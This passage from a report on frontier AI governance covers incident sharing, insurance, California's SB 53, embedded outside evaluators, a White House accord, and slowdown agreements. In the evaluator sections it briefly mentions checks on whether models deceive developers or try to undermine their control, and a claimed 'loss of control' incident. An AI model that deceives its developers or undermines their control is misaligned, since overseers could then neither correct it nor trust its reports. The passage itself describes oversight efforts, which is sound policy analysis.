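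A more limited exchange might still work. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share reports of incidents, near misses and dangerous capabilities, and that only those who contribute reports receive them. Commercially sensitive details of how a company trains its models would go only to the government. Six large companies already exchange some safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, but *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that the Forum has published very little about how the exchange works.

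### Insurance as a form of regulation

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that insurers could make AI developers more careful. Insurance often has the opposite effect, called moral hazard, because people take less care when someone else will pay for an accident. An insurer can counter this by inspecting its customers, charging careless ones more or refusing to cover them. Trout thinks insurance would add the most where an accident would be catastrophic and would mainly hurt people who aren't customers, since companies already have commercial reasons to prevent the faults their customers notice.

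Suppose a start-up worth $10 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage. The average damage is $100 million a year, but the company can't lose more than it owns, so its own average loss is only $10 million a year. It would save money by rejecting a precaution that removed the danger for $30 million a year. If the law required it to insure against the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be at least $100 million a year. The precaution would then pay for itself if the insurer checked that it was in place and lowered the premium to match.

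It is difficult to find an insurer that could pay $100 billion, or one that could estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance for a technology without a long record. Insurers have also failed as regulators in other industries. Trout acknowledges cases in which they underpriced risks to win business, or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information.

For these reasons Trout does not favour a general requirement to buy insurance. He would instead require a few major developers to insure against catastrophes, which ordinary policies typically exclude, with one specialised insurer covering them all. Ideally the developers would own it jointly, as the power companies own theirs, so that each had a financial reason to object when another took too much risk. No developer could meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owned. Trout works for an AI insurance business that could gain from such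 a law, although he says it did not fund the research.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, protects employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents at companies that train the most powerful models. The company may not use a contract to stop these employees from reporting a concern to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate, and it may not punish them for doing so. The protection applies if they have reasonable cause to believe either that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

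Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and inform directors and officers quarterly. If an employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. This burden of proof is more favourable to the employee than the one Thiokol's engineers faced before Challenger's launch.

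The protection does not cover everyone who might notice a problem. A product engineer who sees her team skip a safety test probably falls outside SB 53's definition, though California's general whistleblower law may protect her if she reports illegal conduct. Halving the length of a test is not illegal in itself, but it could be if the company had promised the longer test, because SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. They must also publish their reasons for any material change to a framework within 30 days of making it. Google DeepMind and xAI gave no clear reasons for the changes they made in 2025, before this rule applied.

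A company can reduce this risk by promising less. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. He worries that companies will submit one document to comply with the law and use another to make their real decisions.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, addresses culture more directly. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to promoting a healthy risk culture. Suggested indicators include leaders who explain the company's framework to staff, freedom to challenge decisions about risk, and incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking. The chapter also suggests anonymous surveys on whether staff feel comfortable raising concerns, and checks that managers act on reports. These resemble the more useful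 questions in the nuclear survey because they concern how people respond to bad news.

The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which gave the European Commission power to fine developers of these models from August 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. The indicators are examples, so a company could run a survey and change nothing.

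Amodei no longer thinks transparency is enough. Anthropic had backed SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. In June 2026 he called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency with the power to block a dangerous model. In November he added risk assessments, audits and evaluators inside the companies to the list of what legislation should require (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He wants any federal law to leave states free to go further in most areas, whereas Leading the Future wants a federal law that overrides state laws.

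Lawsuits may reveal more about a company's culture than any of these laws. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over an internal culture that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Bonta described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a loss of control. He has not yet proved his claims, but a lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal messages, including any that show why it shortened a test.

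### Evaluators inside the companies

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that each leading company give a team of outside evaluators continuous access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the company trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other companies, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

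An evaluator who sees only the finished model can't tell how the company treats warnings. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argues that many risks depend as much on the procedures and norms around a model as on the model itself. Apollo sells evaluations, so it has a financial interest in this argument, but Boeing's MCAS flight-control software illustrates the point well. A test flight could have shown what the software did, but only meeting minutes showed that staff had chosen its description to avoid extra pilot training.

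Both companies had started by late November, on quite different terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six people from METR | Teams from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Task | Assess risks, incidents and safety practices | Separate projects, such as whether models try to undermine their developers' control |
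| Talking to staff | Staff can speak to METR as they would to a colleague, apart from a few excluded subjects | For Apollo, substantive talks with staff who are not pre-approved must go through OpenAI |
| Publishing | Anthropic cannot veto a report but can demand redactions in set categories | Evaluators publish after OpenAI redacts confidential information |

METR's team has company computers, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Its access excludes customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Only METR has this level of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them.

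METR's team of six may be too small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. He thinks METR's team would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents. METR also depends on Anthropic's permission, unlike bank examiners, who have the power of the state behind them. Its access has already led to one useful disagreement, over whether Anthropic's models had crossed an early warning threshold.

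OpenAI's programme falls short of what Altman promised. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. The article also quotes OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects the relationships to deepen. Evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Tomek Korbak, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise". He had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside groups investigating the Hugging Face attack.

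These limits make it harder to detect a change in culture than to find a fault in a model. Evaluators can use training data and unreleased models, which OpenAI does share, to check whether a model deceives its developers. Everyday messages are more likely to show whether staff have started to call the tests "the delay", or whether a researcher dropped a concern after a colleague mocked it. Even evaluators with full access could still miss some problems, because employees might write more carefully if they knew evaluators were reading.

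OpenAI did allow some scrutiny of its own restrictions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month project by a team of six and says Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of evaluators and the fact that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

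### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page document calls for each company to have technical controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the rest. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that Trump called this "self-policing".

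The accord is voluntary and names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor and still say it had complied. Avani Desai, who runs a firm that sells such audits, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal, according to the headline of Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*. Her firm would benefit from stricter rules on who may audit, but letting a company choose and pay its own auditor does create a conflict of interest.

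The accord's signatories met officials on 3 December to set deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. Each will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by the end of January. OpenAI presents its November agreements as part of how it is meeting the accord. In early December none of these deadlines had passed, so there was little evidence of whether the accord had changed anything at the other companies.

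Even a weak accord could make some difference to competition, because Meta and SpaceX, which had made no promise like Anthropic's, have now agreed to pay for an auditor too. But that cost is small, and the accord doesn't require anyone to delay a launch when the auditor finds a problem.

### Agreements to slow down

Amodei's second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development. Such an agreement is appealing because a delay costs each company much less if its rivals delay too. Suppose two companies are each considering four more weeks of tests. The tests would save a company $100 million in later trouble on average, and the delay would cost it $50 million in sales. If only one company waits, it loses another $250 million of business to its rival. With these invented figures, each company would gain or lose the following amounts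 compared with both launching now.

| | Rival waits | Rival launches |
|---|---|---|
| Company waits | +$50 million | −$200 million |
| Company launches | +$250 million | 0 |

Both companies do better if they both wait than if they both launch. But each gains by launching whatever the other does, so a promise to wait would probably fail on its own. If evaluators were certain to catch a company that broke the promise, a penalty of more than $200 million would make the promise worth keeping. If they would catch only four violations in five, the penalty would have to exceed $250 million.

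American companies can't simply write such a penalty into a contract, because an agreement between competitors to hold back a product limits output, one of the main things antitrust law exists to prevent. Felstead argues that even an unfounded fear of prosecution may discourage companies from cooperating on safety. In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on what they would allow. Sharing test methods or incident reports should carry less legal risk than agreeing on launch dates. Felstead suggests that Congress could adapt existing laws that protect information sharing and joint research. A law that imposed the same limit on every company would largely avoid the problem, since companies would be obeying the law rather than making a deal with each other.

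Somebody also has to check that companies comply. An evaluator with good access can confirm that a four-week test took place. The limit Amodei proposed in November, on how far AI may speed up the building of its successors, is much harder to check because even Anthropic finds that speedup difficult to measure. Chinese developers are harder still to check, and Amodei's third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, depends on them. Trump rejected a slowdown. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that China's Global Times said Amodei wanted to curb Chinese AI through "regulatory monopolies".

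Critics in the United States also ask whom a slowdown would protect. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can cause a race to the bottom, but notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Karpf objects to industry self-regulation. Amodei largely accepts that point in the November essay, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

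Whether a limit protects the leading companies depends on how lawmakers write it. If every company may improve its models only at a fixed rate, the leader stays ahead for as long as the rule lasts. If the limit applies only to models above a certain level of capability, smaller companies can catch up. That is fairer to them, but the race model suggests that a leader with a smaller lead takes fewer precautions once the limit ends. Compliance costs also affect whether a rule protects the leaders. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their main duties on companies with large revenues, but Lawfare reports that start-ups dispute that this spares them those costs.

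### What disclosure reveals about campaigns

Companies and legislators can better judge how much to discount a message if they know who paid for it. American election law already requires super PACs to report their donors and spending, and journalists used those reports to trace the money behind the two AI networks. Lobbyists must also report each quarter which subjects they raised.

Disclosure rules mostly concern candidates and officials. A non-profit that pays for posts about Chinese AI, without mentioning a candidate, generally need not reveal its donors. The Federal Election Commission doesn't require influencers to disclose that a campaign has paid them. The Federal Trade Commission does expect influencers to disclose payment when they advertise products, but a post claiming that safety rules help China isn't a product advertisement. Donors can also send money through a company set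 up for the purpose, so that the filing names the company and not the donor.

Congress could require any paid political post to carry a visible label naming its main funder. The rule should apply equally to groups that warn about AI and groups that attack the warnings. Some donors have good reasons to fear harassment, but exempting donations below several thousand dollars would spare most individuals. Disclosure would do little about the messages that probably matter most to a company's staff, because those come openly from their own chief executive or a large customer.

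Restricting what campaigns may say would be a poor remedy. In *Citizens United* (2010) the US Supreme Court struck down limits on independent political spending by companies but upheld disclosure rules, so a ban would probably fail in court. It would also silence people who correctly argue that a particular test is useless. A government official would have to decide which claims about AI risk were misleading, and in September 2026 the president called one of the main warnings a hoax. An official who agreed with him could use that power against Coxon or METR.
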